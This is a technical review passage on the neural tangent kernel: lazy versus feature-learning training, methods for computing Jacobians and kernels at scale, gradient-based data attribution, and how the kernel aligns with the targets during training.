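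Liu and colleagues also show that H can stay large in very wide networks. If we apply a nonlinear function φ to the output f, the second derivatives of φ(f) are φ′(f)H + φ″(f)∇f∇fᵀ. The second term has size |φ″(f)| K(x, x), which is of order 1 at any width, so J changes during training even though each weight moves only slightly. A narrow layer in the middle of a wide network has a similar effect. Its few activations can change by an amount of order 1, and the gradients of the weights applied to them change in proportion. Such networks may still train well, because convergence only requires the eigenvalues of K to stay away from zero.

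### Lazy training and the scale of the output

Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, trace the effect to the scale of the model's output. They call it lazy training when a model follows nearly the same path as its linearisation until training stops. Their criterion compares two effects of one small gradient step. The loss falls by a fraction of about η|∇L|²/L, and J changes by a fraction of at most η|∇L||D²f|/|J|, where D²f contains the second derivatives of all the outputs and |J| is the largest singular value of J. If the first fraction is much larger than the second, the loss can fall substantially before J changes much. For squared loss, this is the case when

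κ = |r| |D²f| / |J|²

is much smaller than 1. In the running example, |r| = 2.24, |D²f| = 1 and |J|² = 3.41, so κ is about 0.65. In the widened example it is 0.65/√m.

Multiplying the output by α multiplies |D²f| by α and |J|² by α². So κ falls as 1/α, provided the residuals do not grow with α. To ensure this, we can centre the output by subtracting its initial value and train α(f(x; θ) − f(x; θ₀)) towards the remaining changes, which are 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = 0. The linearised solution is then (0.5, 0.5, 1)/α, and the scaled output of the true network at x = 1 is

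α(Δa + Δb + ΔaΔb + Δc) = 2 + 0.25/α.

With α = 10, the error is 0.025, even though the network still has only one hidden unit. K grows by a factor of α², so the learning rate has to shrink by the same factor. Chizat and colleagues prove that, over a fixed training time, the parameters of any smooth model with zero initial output move by order 1/α, and its outputs stay within order 1/α of the linearised model's outputs.

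The scale of the initial weights has a similar effect. In a ReLU network with q layers and no biases, multiplying every weight by s multiplies the output by s^q, so large initial weights lead to lazy training if the initial output stays bounded. Small initial weights have the opposite effect. If the running example starts at a = b = 0.1, the linearised solution has to change a and b by 9.95 each to fit the slope, but these changes would give the true network a slope of 101 instead of 2. At a = b = 0, the gradients for a and b vanish and the linearised network cannot change its slope at all. Ziyin, Xu and colleagues (2026) show in *Neural Quadratic Forms* that the leading term near zero weights is quadratic for perceptrons, attention layers and several other common architectures. They use this to explain why the loss can stay level for a long time and then fall suddenly, which a kernel frozen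 at initialisation does not capture.

Liu and colleagues object that rescaling does not explain why ordinary wide networks are lazy. With zero initial output, multiplying the output by α is equivalent to dividing the targets by α, which is not done in the standard setting. The residuals there are of order 1, and κ is small because |D²f|/|J|² is small. But the two explanations are more similar than they seem, because the factor 1/α can be assigned to either the residuals or |D²f|/|J|². The two-layer network is √m times the plain average (1/m) Σ v_i σ(w_i x). For this average, |D²f| and |J|² are both of order 1/m, so their ratio is of order 1. Multiplying by α = √m reduces the ratio to order 1/√m, which is the small curvature that Liu and colleagues describe. The random signs of the v_i keep the initial output from growing with √m.

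Lazy training gave worse test results in the experiments of Chizat and colleagues. They trained two-layer networks with 100-dimensional inputs on data from a small network with three hidden units. As m increased, the test error rose with the factor 1/√m but stayed near zero with the factor 1/m. They also used α = 10⁷ to linearise two image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. A wide VGG-11 network reached 61.7% test accuracy, against 89.7% with ordinary training, and a wide ResNet reached 56.7%, against 91.0%. The linearised VGG-11 also reached only 61.0% on its training images, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to the very uneven eigenvalues of K. The gap therefore reflects slow fitting as well as any loss from keeping the features fixed.

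### Parameterisations that preserve feature learning

The plain average does not become lazy at any width if the learning rate for the weights grows in proportion to m. Suppose we replace every hidden unit with two identical copies. The average is unchanged, the gradient for each copy halves and the learning rate doubles, so every weight follows the same path. The linearised network is also unchanged, so the linearisation error stays the same. The earlier claim that each weight moves by 1/√m fails here because the gradients are of order 1/m and the learning rate is of order m, so each weight moves by an amount of order 1.

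The law of large numbers still applies, so the infinite-width limit exists, but in this limit the distribution of (v_i, w_i) becomes deterministic and evolves during training. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) describes this mean-field limit with a partial differential equation. Each unit's motion depends on the distribution of all the others, and J changes as the distribution does.

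In a deep network, putting the factor 1/m in every layer makes the signals beyond the first layer vanish at initialisation as the width grows, as *Training Integrable Parameterizations of Deep Neural Networks in the Infinite-Width Limit* (2021) points out. Yang and Hu (2020), in *Feature Learning in Infinite-Width Neural Networks*, start from the standard parameterisation, where initial weights have a variance of one over the number of inputs to the layer and all layers share a learning rate. Lee and colleagues had shown that this parameterisation becomes lazy with a learning rate proportional to 1/√m² = 1/m. If the rate is proportional to 1/√m, the output grows as √m after a single step. Yang and Hu divide the output by √m and keep the learning rate of order 1, so features can change while the output stays finite. They also rescale the first layer so that every layer learns. They call this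 the maximal update parameterisation (μP) because each weight matrix changes about as much as it can without making the activations or the output blow up. For two-layer networks, μP is equivalent to the plain average.

*A Spectral Condition for Feature Learning* (2023) restates μP as a rule that the largest singular value of each weight matrix should be of order √(outputs/inputs). For a last layer with m inputs and one output, that is 1/√m. The standard initialisation gives about 1, which is too large by the same factor of √m that Yang and Hu divide out.

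### Large learning rates, great depth and large datasets

The estimate that each weight moves by 1/√m assumes that the residuals stay of order 1. In the catapult effect they grow to order √m, so the weights move by order 1 and K changes substantially however wide the network is. The theorem of Lee and colleagues rules this out by limiting the learning rate. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2026) suggests that ordinary networks learn features under the standard parameterisation partly because practitioners use larger steps than the infinite-width analysis allows, and partly because real networks have finite width.

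The theorems also keep the depth fixed while the width grows. In a deep linear network, for example, each random layer multiplies the squared length of the signal by a factor with mean 1 and variance 2/m, so after l layers the logarithm of the squared length has a variance of about 2l/m. If the depth equals the width, this variance is about 2, and the squared length typically differs between initialisations by a factor of about four. K contains products of these lengths, so it remains random at initialisation even when the width is very large, and the argument fails before training starts. The constants in the theorem of Lee and colleagues also depend on the depth. One way to account for the movement of K in finite networks is to add finite-width corrections to the limiting theory, and Golikov cites two papers that do so.

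The weights may have to move further to fit a larger dataset. The squared distance from θ₀ to the linearised solution is r(0)ᵀK⁻¹r(0). If the examples' gradient vectors were perpendicular and of length 1, this would equal |r(0)|², which grows in proportion to n. Each of the m units would then move by about √(n/m) instead of 1/√m, and this distance is small only when n is much smaller than m. If n exceeds the number of parameters, K is singular, λ_min is zero and the bound on the distance is infinite.

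Real datasets can be easier than this, because much of the residual often lies along a few patterns with large eigenvalues, which the network can fit with little parameter movement. Lee and colleagues found that the linearisation error grew with the size of the dataset and shrank with width. A residual network with 1,024 channels per layer still closely matched its linearisation on all 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. A network with too few parameters to fit the data can also train lazily if its output scale is large enough. Chizat and colleagues prove that gradient flow then converges to a local minimum near θ₀, but parameters farther away may give a lower loss.

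## Computing the Jacobian and its kernel for real networks

We cannot work out from the theorems about wide networks how much J changes in a particular network of ordinary width, so we have to compute J, or quantities that depend on it, for that network. The main difficulty is size. For a classifier with 11 million parameters, trained on the 50,000 images and ten classes of CIFAR-10, J has 500,000 rows and 11 million columns. That is 5.5 trillion entries, or about 22 terabytes at 4 bytes each. K has 250 billion entries, or about 1 terabyte. For ImageNet, which has over a million images in 1,000 classes, K would take up 13.1 exabytes at 8 bytes per entry, as Ameli, van der Heide and colleagues (2025) calculate in *Determinant Estimation under Memory Constraints and Neural Scaling Laws*.

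### Rows of J and products with J

Automatic differentiation applies the chain rule to each elementary operation in a program. Reverse mode works backwards from an output, and one backward pass gives the derivatives of a single number with respect to all p parameters. A backward pass takes as long as a forward pass, up to a small constant factor. A network with m outputs therefore needs nm backward passes, one for each row of J. In the CIFAR-10 example that is 500,000 backward passes, about as much computation as ten passes through the training set. Generating the rows is feasible, and most of the memory and computation goes into storing them and multiplying them together.

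Training code normally adds up the gradients in a batch, but along the way it computes what we need for the individual rows of the Jacobian. For a linear layer z = Wa, the gradient of an output with respect to W is the outer product gaᵀ, where a is the layer's input and g is the gradient of the output with respect to z. If the layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, a and g together have 2,000 entries and gaᵀ has a million. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) records these factors during ordinary backward passes, without changing the training loop. In a language model the same weights act on every token, so the gradient is a sum of one outer product per token. Storing the factors then saves space only for short sequences, which means fewer than 2,048 tokens for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs.

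Many calculations need only the product of J or Jᵀ with a vector. To get Jᵀv, we weight the outputs by the entries of v, add them up and run a backward pass on the sum. To get Jw, we use forward-mode differentiation, which computes the rate of change of every intermediate result as the parameters move in the direction w. Setting w = Jᵀv gives Kv = J(Jᵀv) without storing J or K. In the three-parameter example, Jᵀr = (−2, −2, −3), and multiplying this by J gives Kr = (−7, −3).

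*Convergence and Sketching-Based Efficient Computation of Neural Tangent Kernel Weights* (2025) estimates JJᵀv without forward mode by moving the parameters a small distance along Jᵀv and dividing the change in the outputs by the step size. In the example, the gradient step with η = 0.1 raised the outputs by 0.36 and 0.15, which gives the estimate (−7.2, −3). The error shrinks as the step gets smaller.

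### Exact algorithms for K

*Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel* (Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz, 2022) compares three exact ways to compute K. The obvious one, Jacobian contraction, computes the rows of J and takes all their inner products. In the CIFAR-10 example, the inner products need about 2.75 × 10¹⁸ multiplications, which is thousands of times more work than computing the rows if a forward pass takes a billion multiplications.

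The second algorithm multiplies K by each column of the identity matrix, using the products described above. It avoids the inner products of long gradient vectors but needs m passes for every pair of examples. In a fully connected network, a forward pass uses each weight once, so this reduces the computation by a factor of about m. Convolutional networks apply each weight at many positions in the image, so a forward pass takes many more operations than there are parameters, and the reduction can disappear.

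The third algorithm, structured derivatives, never forms the gradients with respect to the weights. For two examples, a linear layer contributes (a·a′) times an m by m matrix to K, and that matrix is computed from the gradients with respect to z. The table gives the time for each algorithm up to constant factors, where F is the time for one forward pass. The fully connected network has L layers of width W. The last column uses n = 1,000, m = 10, L = 10 and W = 1,000.

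| Algorithm | Time, any network | Time, fully connected | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian contraction | nmF + n²m²p | n²m²LW² + n²m³W | 1.0 × 10¹⁵ |
| NTK-vector products | n²mF | n²mLW² + n²m²W | 1.0 × 10¹⁴ |
| Structured derivatives | nmF + a term that depends on the layer types | nmLW² + n²m²LW + n²m³ | 1.1 × 10¹² |

Structured derivatives need a hand-written rule for each type of operation. At publication, Novak and colleagues had rules for 21 of the 56 linear operations in JAX, the software framework they used, which was enough for residual networks and vision transformers. On ImageNet models, this was often the only one of the three algorithms that could compute the full 1,000 by 1,000 block of K for a pair of images without running out of memory. Storing K takes n²m² entries whichever algorithm is used, so larger problems require approximations.

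### Projecting the gradients

Random projection shortens the rows of J by multiplying each gradient vector by a random k by p matrix whose entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1/k. The inner product of two projected vectors equals g_i·g_j on average, with a typical error between 1 and 1.4 times |g_i||g_j|/√k, or about 2% of |g_i||g_j| for k = 4,096. The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees a small error for all pairs at once if k grows in proportion to the logarithm of the number of vectors, regardless of p. In the CIFAR-10 example, J shrinks from 22 terabytes to 8 gigabytes.

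The projection error scales with the lengths of the gradients, so it can be larger than the inner product of two nearly perpendicular gradients. The projected kernel has at most k nonzero eigenvalues. With k = 4,096, at least 495,904 of the 500,000 eigenvalues are zero, so the projection cannot describe most of the slow patterns in training.

The projection matrix can be too large to store. *LoRIF* (Li, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution, projecting a and g separately in each layer. Projecting each to 64 entries gives a 64 by 64 gradient, which again has 4,096 entries. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, the two small projection matrices have about 524,000 entries in total, whereas a single large one would have 69 billion. Separate projection is less accurate for the same k, because the errors in a·a′ and g·g′ are of order 1/√64, although errors from different layers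 partly cancel.

### Fewer outputs or fewer examples

An n by n kernel has m² times fewer entries than K. We can get one by picking a single class or by adding up the kernels of the m classes, which is the trace over outputs. Differentiating the sum of the outputs is faster than adding up the kernels because it needs only one backward pass per example, but the resulting kernel also includes the products between different classes. The reduction in inversion time is even larger than the reduction in size, because inverting K takes time proportional to (nm)³ (*On the Low Rank Theory of Data Shapley*, 2026). With ten classes, a single n by n kernel is 1,000 times faster to invert.

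These reduced kernels leave out how fitting one class changes the outputs for the others. How much this matters seems to vary a lot. Ameli and colleagues computed (log det K)/n, which is very sensitive to small eigenvalues. For a ResNet18 on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the exact value was −15.5 and a one-output approximation was −14.9. For a MobileNet on 2,500 handwritten digits, they were −81.0 and −19.9.

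Subsampling the examples is also common. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) uses about 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from two classes because of limited GPU memory. The kernel of a subset is an exact block of K, and for a random subset the largest eigenvalues of K/n are usually close to those for the full dataset. But a kernel with 2,000 rows has only 2,000 eigenvalues, so we can't learn much from it about the smallest eigenvalues of the full kernel.

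We can also approximate the rest of K from a subset of the inputs by projecting every gradient vector onto the span of the subset's gradients. In the running example, keeping only x = 1 gives [[3, 1], [1, 1/3]], but the last entry should be 1. The missing 2/3 is the squared length of the part of the gradient at x = 0 that is perpendicular to the gradient at x = 1.

Mahowald, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Analysis of the Distilled Neural Tangent Kernel*, choose the subset more carefully, by synthesising a small set of images whose gradients span nearly the same space as those of the full dataset. This reduced the number of gradients by a factor of 20 to 100. Combined with projection, it cut time and storage up to about 100,000-fold on a mid-sized image classification task. They estimate that, without these savings, even a one-output kernel for a ResNet50 on all of ImageNet would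 need at least 4.2 × 10¹⁹ operations.

### Eigenvalues and traces without K

If we need only the largest eigenvalues, we can multiply a vector by K repeatedly. Each multiplication stretches the component along u_k by λ_k, so the top eigenvector soon dominates. In the example, starting from (1, 0) gives (3, 1), (10, 4) and (34, 14). The last step multiplies the first entry by 3.4, close to the top eigenvalue of 3.41. The Lanczos method uses the same products more efficiently. We can therefore find the largest stable learning rate for full-batch training without storing K.

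Small eigenvalues are much harder to compute this way. When Ameli and colleagues used a Lanczos-based method to estimate the log-determinant of a 500,000 by 500,000 kernel, their estimate was off by 55% after 1.8 days of computing.

The trace of K is the sum of the squared lengths of the rows of J, so computing it takes no inner products between examples. It can also be estimated by |Jᵀv|², where v is a random vector of +1s and −1s, and this estimate equals the trace on average. In the example, the trace is 4, and the estimate is 6 for v = (1, 1) and 2 for v = (1, −1).

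Nikolaou, Scheunemann and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Reach*, combine the trace with the ordinary gradient to find which eigenvalues are currently driving the loss down. For squared loss, their measure is

|Jᵀr|²/(|r|² tr K),

which is an average of the eigenvalues of K, weighted by how much of the squared residual lies along each eigenvector and divided by the trace. In the example it is 17/(5 × 4) = 0.85, just below the largest possible value of 0.854, because nearly all the residual lies in the fast pattern. Nikolaou and colleagues tracked this number while training language models, where it fell over time. The measurement less than doubled the total computation and memory.

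### The largest kernels so far

The largest complete kernel in the recent literature appears to be the one that Ameli and colleagues computed for a ResNet50 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, with all ten outputs. It has 500,000 rows and occupies nearly a terabyte in 32-bit precision. They wanted its log-determinant, which researchers use to compare models and measure the complexity of a learning problem. Their program read the matrix from disk in blocks and took 8.8 days on one GPU. Extrapolating the log-determinant from 5,000 images took an hour and a half and gave a value within 0.02% of the one from the full computation.

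That agreement is with a 32-bit kernel, though, where rounding matters. The largest eigenvalue in their kernels was more than 10¹² times the smallest, while 32-bit numbers are accurate to roughly one part in a million. In the MobileNet test, the 32-bit value was −69.4 instead of −81.0.

Researchers have worked with larger networks by not storing K. *The Global Empirical NTK* (2026) applies matrix-free products to pretrained Pythia language models with 70 to 410 million parameters. Its kernel describes the hidden states of the transformer blocks instead of the final outputs. Liu, Zhou and colleagues computed gradient inner products for models with up to 110 billion parameters on four GPUs, using 512 training sequences. These were gradients of the loss, whose inner products are r_i r_j K_ij for a single output and squared loss.

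Small networks can have useful kernels too. Kaplan, Kotliar and Sengupta (2026), in *Learning the Geometry of Materials Space with Trained Neural Tangent Kernels*, computed K over 16,414 compounds for a trained network that predicts the temperature at which a compound becomes superconducting. They used it to find materials that are similar under the kernel. For example, CeCoIn₅ and YbRh₂Si₂ are near neighbours that have no elements in common, but both show heavy-fermion behaviour, in which electrons act as if they were very massive. Kernel regression with the trained kernel had a mean error of 2.24 kelvin, compared with 2.11 for the network itself and 21.7 for the kernel at initialisation.

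### Tracing predictions to training examples

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a particular output of a trained network. The direct test is to remove the example and retrain, which is too expensive to do for every example. If we instead linearise the network at its final parameters, removing an example becomes a problem in linear regression with a known answer. Under squared loss, when JᵀJ is invertible, the output at x changes by

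g(x)ᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g_i r_i/(1 − h_i), where h_i = g_iᵀ(JᵀJ)⁻¹g_i.

In a network with more parameters than examples, JᵀJ is not invertible, and it is usually too large to store anyway. Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023), in *TRAK*, solve both problems by projecting the gradients to k entries, with k below n. If φ_i is the projected gradient of example i and Φ is the matrix with these vectors as rows, their score for a classifier is

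φ(x)ᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ_i (1 − q_i),

where q_i is the probability that the network assigns to the correct class of example i. The factor 1 − q_i takes the place of the residual. They drop the denominator because it made little difference in practice. They then average over several networks trained on random subsets of the data and set the smallest scores to zero.

To test the scores, Park and colleagues trained networks on 100 random halves of the training set. For each half, they added up the scores of the included examples, then measured the rank correlation between these sums and the networks' actual outputs. TRAK did about as well as a method that fits its scores to thousands of retrained networks, and used over 100 times less computation.

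The projection and the inverse matrix both strongly affect quality. Li and colleagues ran the same kind of test on GPT-2 small (124 million parameters). Plain inner products of projected gradients had a rank correlation of only 0.06 with the results of retraining. Including the inverse raised this to 0.31 with the same 575 GiB of stored gradients. A method that approximates the curvature without projecting the gradients reached 0.39, but it took 20 hours to answer a set of queries that took 211 seconds with projected gradients. So kernel similarity predicts influence poorly unless we also account for how the training gradients overlap.

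Storage is the main constraint for larger models. A single gradient of an 8-billion-parameter model takes 16 gigabytes in half precision, as Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026) note in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*. They project each gradient and keep only the sign of each entry, plus one scale per layer, which takes less than 16 kilobytes per example. On models with up to 32 billion parameters, their method remained competitive with methods that used over 100 times as much storage.

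Li and colleagues instead approximate each layer's projected gradient with a single outer product. On a 7-billion-parameter model, this cut storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 queries from 782 to 36 seconds, with a small loss of quality. They also indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for a 70-billion-parameter model. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) adapts these compressed gradients to trace a loss of safety in language models to particular training documents. Other researchers use projected gradients to predict fine-tuning time.

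Building an index still requires a backward pass over every training example, which takes substantial extra compute for a language model that trains for only a few epochs. Li and colleagues did not test their method on pretraining data. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) used projected gradients at pretraining scale, for an 8-billion-parameter model and the 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) of its pretraining data.

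## How the Jacobian changes during ordinary training

In a network of ordinary width trained with an ordinary learning rate, J changes a great deal, most rapidly in the first few passes through the data. These changes tend to help the network fit the targets faster.

### The rate of change of J

Row i of J is g_i, the gradient of the output on example i. When the parameters move, g_i changes by the second derivatives of that output times the movement. Under gradient flow the parameters move at the rate −Jᵀr/n, so

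dg_i/dt = −H_i Jᵀr/n,

where H_i = ∇²f(x_i; θ) is the p by p matrix of second derivatives for example i. The linearised network sets every H_i to zero, and in very wide networks the H_i are small. J also stops changing when the loss gradient vanishes, so it moves most while the residuals are large.

In the running example, f(x) = abx + c, the matrix H for x = 1 has a 1 in the (a, b) and (b, a) positions and zeros elsewhere, so multiplying a vector by H swaps the first two entries and sets the third to zero. At the start, −Jᵀr/n is (1, 1, 1.5), so the Jacobian row for x = 1, which is (1, 1, 1), changes at the rate (1, 1, 0). A step with η = 0.1 takes it to (1.1, 1.1, 1). The second derivatives for x = 0 are all zero, so that row stays at (0, 0, 1).

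The product rule gives the change in the kernel:

dK_ij/dt = −(1/n) Σ_k r_k (g_jᵀH_i g_k + g_iᵀH_j g_k).

In the example, K(1, 1) starts at 3 and grows at a rate of 4. After the first step it is 3.42, compared with a first-order estimate of 3.4.

The equation dr/dt = −Kr/n from the linearised network remains exact for a real network under gradient flow, provided K is the current kernel. But K is hard to predict, because its rate of change depends on second derivatives of the network's outputs, whose rate of change depends on third derivatives, and so on. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Function-Space Approach to the Statistical Mechanics of Learning Dynamics*, call this the closure problem. They point out that two parameter settings with the same errors and the same kernel can have kernels that later change differently. Lazy training avoids the problem by keeping K fixed. Most theories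 of feature learning avoid it by using a model or a limit in which the higher terms become manageable.

### How quickly the kernel moves

An early large measurement came from Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*. They trained ResNet20 and several other convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and compared the kernels K and K′ at different times with the kernel distance

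S = 1 − Tr(KK′)/(|K||K′|).

Here Tr(KK′) is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and |K| is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of K. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two kernels, so it is zero when one is a multiple of the other. The kernel velocity is the distance between kernels 0.4 epochs apart, divided by 0.4, where an epoch is one pass through the training set.

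The kernel distance ignores scale, so it can be small even when the eigenvalues have changed a lot. In the running example, gradient flow takes K from [[3, 1], [1, 1]] to [[5, 1], [1, 1]]. The kernel distance is only 0.018, although the largest eigenvalue has grown by 53%. *Linearized Attention Cannot Enter the Kernel Regime at Any Practical Width* (2026) reports a more serious case, comparing finite networks with their infinite-width limit. For a simplified attention layer without the softmax, the cosine distance between the two kernels fell steadily up to a width of 4,096, but the distance between the two functions did not. The kernels' eigenvectors were converging while the data greatly amplified the eigenvalues. A small kernel distance is therefore weak evidence that a network is close to linear.

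A large kernel distance is good evidence that the Jacobian has changed, and Fort and colleagues found large distances. The kernel K changed rapidly for the first two to three epochs, then kept changing at a low, constant rate. Their main runs lowered the learning rate late in training, which could have caused the slowdown, so they repeated the experiment with a constant learning rate and saw the same pattern.

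The fast phase coincided with a change in how minibatch noise affected where training ended. One experiment trained copies of a partly trained network on different random minibatches. Copies made in the first epochs ended in separate regions of low loss, with a barrier of high error on the straight line between them. Copies made after two or three epochs ended in the same region. The height of the barrier fell together with the kernel velocity.

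To find out whether the change in K was useful, Fort and colleagues trained a network normally up to a chosen epoch, then froze J and continued with the linearised network. Freezing at epoch 0 gives the usual kernel at initialisation. Compared with that, freezing after three or four epochs cut the error by at least a factor of 3. Freezing after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the full 200, gave about the same error as ordinary training to the end. They chose the stopping time of the linearised runs by test error, which makes the kernel's reported error somewhat too low at every freezing time.

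The early advantage of ordinary training could have come from large learning rates. To test this, Fort and colleagues also continued training the full network from each epoch at the lowest learning rate that still converged within 1,000 epochs. The full network still beat the linearised one, but only when they switched during the first few epochs. Small steps do not make a finite-width network lazy, and in the running example the linearisation error likewise remains as η goes to zero.

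The later drift seems to depend on the network and on the measure. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracked the kernel K of a vision transformer over 800 epochs. K changed mostly in the first 50 epochs and looked the same at every checkpoint from epoch 219 on, but it covered only ten training examples.

### Why the kernel aligns with the targets

Let u = −r/|r| be the unit vector in output space that points from the current outputs to the targets. The number uᵀKu = |Jᵀu|² sets how quickly training moves the outputs in that direction. Holding u fixed and applying the equation for the rows of J gives its rate of change:

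(2|r|/n) wᵀ(Σ u_i H_i)w, where w = Jᵀu.

The parameters are moving along w, and the quadratic form is the second derivative along w of the outputs' progress towards the targets. K therefore grows in the target direction if each step along w makes more progress than the last. In the running example, uᵀKu starts at 3.4 and grows at a rate of 3.2.

K usually grows during training when a network's outputs have to grow, because its layers multiply each other, as a and b do in the running example. It falls when the outputs have to shrink, as in the catapult model of Lewkowycz and colleagues, where the target is 0.

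The running example is too small to show much rotation of the kernel, because its input is a single number. Suppose instead that x is a vector and f(x) = b(a·x), where a is a vector of weights and b a single weight. The gradient with respect to a is bx and the gradient with respect to b is a·x, so

K = b²XXᵀ + ffᵀ/b²,

where the rows of X are the inputs and f is the list of outputs on the training set. The second term is a matrix of rank one along the network's own outputs. As the outputs approach the targets, it becomes a spike along the targets.

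We can calculate the size of the spike exactly in a simple case. Gradient flow keeps |a|² − b² constant, so if both start near zero, |a| and b stay nearly equal. If the inputs are also perpendicular and of length 1, K ends as b²(I + ûûᵀ), where û is the target vector scaled to length 1. The eigenvalue along the targets is twice as large as the others. Each additional layer with a single weight adds another ûûᵀ term inside the parentheses, so with L layers the eigenvalue along the targets is L times as large as the others.

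Bhandarkar and Hanin (2026), in *Investigating the Early Signatures of Feature Learning in Deep Linear Networks*, computed the first step of this process for infinitely wide networks without nonlinearities, in a mean-field parameterisation. Their object is the kernel of a layer's activations, which for the last hidden layer is the part of K that comes from the output weights. At initialisation this kernel is K_x = XXᵀ/D in every layer, where D is the number of input dimensions. One gradient step with learning rate η changes the kernel of layer ℓ to

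K_x + (η²d_ℓ/n²) K_x yyᵀK_x, with d_ℓ = ℓ(ℓ + 1)(2ℓ + 1)/6.

The factor d_ℓ is 1, 5, 14 and 30 for the first four layers, so the spike is much stronger in later layers. The spike points along K_x y, the direction in which the first gradient step moves the outputs.

Alignment did not always improve predictions. Kernel ridge regression with the new kernel gives the old predictor multiplied by a constant of at least 1, and the constant is exactly 1 without a ridge penalty. The spike therefore offsets the penalty's shrinkage, but it also amplifies noise. If the inputs vary equally in all directions, Bhandarkar and Hanin prove that no step size beats a well-tuned ridge penalty on the original kernel. The new kernel has an advantage if the inputs vary much more in one direction and the target depends strongly enough on that direction. When there are one-fifth as many examples as input dimensions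 and the inputs vary very strongly in that direction, they prove an advantage once the signal-to-noise ratio exceeds about 1/16.

For networks with nonlinearities, the evidence is mostly experimental. Beaglehole, Mitliagkas and Agarwala (2024), in *Feature learning as alignment*, studied the weight matrix W of a single layer. The part of each row of J that belongs to this layer is the outer product of the layer's input and the gradient with respect to the layer's output. Gradient descent changes W by a weighted sum of these products, which lines W up with the gradients. They compared WᵀW with the average outer product of the gradients with respect to the layer's input. In one fully connected network, the correlation between the two was 0.93 after training. It fell to 0.53 when they replaced the gradient matrix in the calculation with one that had the same eigenvalues but random eigenvectors.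 Early in training, most of this alignment came from changes in the weights rather than in the gradients.

### Effects on the spectrum

In classification, all examples in a class have the same target, so alignment should make their gradient vectors more similar. Seleznova (2024), in *Analyzing Training Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks*, describes the resulting kernel as approximately block-structured, with larger entries within classes than between them. She uses this structure to analyse the end of training under squared loss and tests the analysis on three architectures and three datasets.

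To see the effect on the eigenvalues, take 1,000 examples in ten equal classes and a kernel for one output, with 1 on the diagonal. Without class structure, every off-diagonal entry is 0.1. With class structure, the off-diagonal entries between examples in the same class are 0.5 and the rest stay at 0.1.

| Pattern of output changes | Number of such patterns | Eigenvalue without class structure | Eigenvalue with class structure |
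|---|---|---|---|
| All examples change together | 1 | 100.9 | 140.5 |
| Classes change relative to each other | 9 | 0.9 | 40.5 |
| Examples change relative to others in their class | 990 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The trace is 1,000 in both cases, so class structure shifts part of this total from the 990 within-class patterns to the class patterns. Errors between classes decay 45 times faster than they would without class structure, while errors within a class decay about half as fast. A mislabelled example differs from the rest of its class, so fitting it depends mostly on the slow within-class patterns. As the largest eigenvalues grow, the largest stable learning rate falls. This growth tends to be slower with small batches.

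Kaplan and colleagues trained a network to predict the transition temperatures of superconductors and found that its kernel had a strongly concentrated spectrum, with fewer than ten eigenvalues between 10⁶ and 10⁹. A two-dimensional embedding of the compounds kept 92% of the variance in the tangent features, and a third dimension raised this only to 95.3%. At initialisation, kernel distances between compounds mostly reflected chemical composition, but training brought many compounds of different composition close together. Compounds that were almost identical under the trained kernel could still differ by about 20 kelvin in transition temperature. The learned similarity reflects chemical families as well as the target, so the aligned kernel contains more than the labels.

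A concentrated spectrum may also help explain why large networks generalise. Kharel, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization in Nonlinear Least Squares via Learned Feature Geometry*, bound the gap between test and training error using J at the end of training. For a model that is linear in its parameters, the quantity in their bound is the effective dimension

d = Σ (μ_k/(μ_k + λ))²,

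where the μ_k are the eigenvalues of G and λ is the strength of the weight decay. Each eigenvalue much larger than λ counts as about 1 and each much smaller one as about 0. For a network they replace the denominator with the full Hessian, so that the formula includes the curvature that G leaves out. If the training error stays bounded, the gap is at most of order √(d/n), whatever the number of parameters. In their experiments the effective dimension based on G was much lower after training than at initialisation. The theory assumes that training has reached a well-behaved local minimum, and it measures test error on new noisy targets for the same inputs, which is easier than predicting at new inputs.

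### Changes after the training set is fitted

J can keep changing after a network has fitted its training set. With weight decay of strength γ, the parameters stop moving only where Jᵀr/n = −γθ, so the residuals do not reach zero, and J can drift for a long time while the training loss hardly changes.

*A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) uses this to explain grokking, in which a network fits its training data early but starts to do well on new data only much later. It puts the small residual left after fitting into the equation for dK/dt and tracks the parts of the kernel that match the task. Earlier measurements, which it reviews, found that K changes substantially before the test error improves. In networks trained on modular arithmetic (such as addition on a clock face), the leading eigenvectors of K come to match Fourier patterns, the periodic functions that suit the task. These measurements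 did not establish why the features changed.

Noise may also have a systematic effect on the kernel. Zhang and colleagues argue that, besides aligning with the residual, K tends to assign its largest eigenvalues to changes in the function that many different parameter settings can produce. For ReLU networks these are smooth changes, because they barely move the points where units switch on and off. The effect grows with the noise and vanishes for gradient flow. Their derivation assumes noise of equal size in all output directions, which adding noise to the labels can produce. Ordinary minibatch noise depends on the residuals, so it is unclear how much of the effect carries over to ordinary training.

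### Fine-tuning pretrained models

Fine-tuning starts after the early phase of training in which J changes fast. If the residuals are also small at the start, the equation for dg_i/dt predicts that J will change little. *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Malladi, Wettig and colleagues, 2022) formalises and tests this argument.

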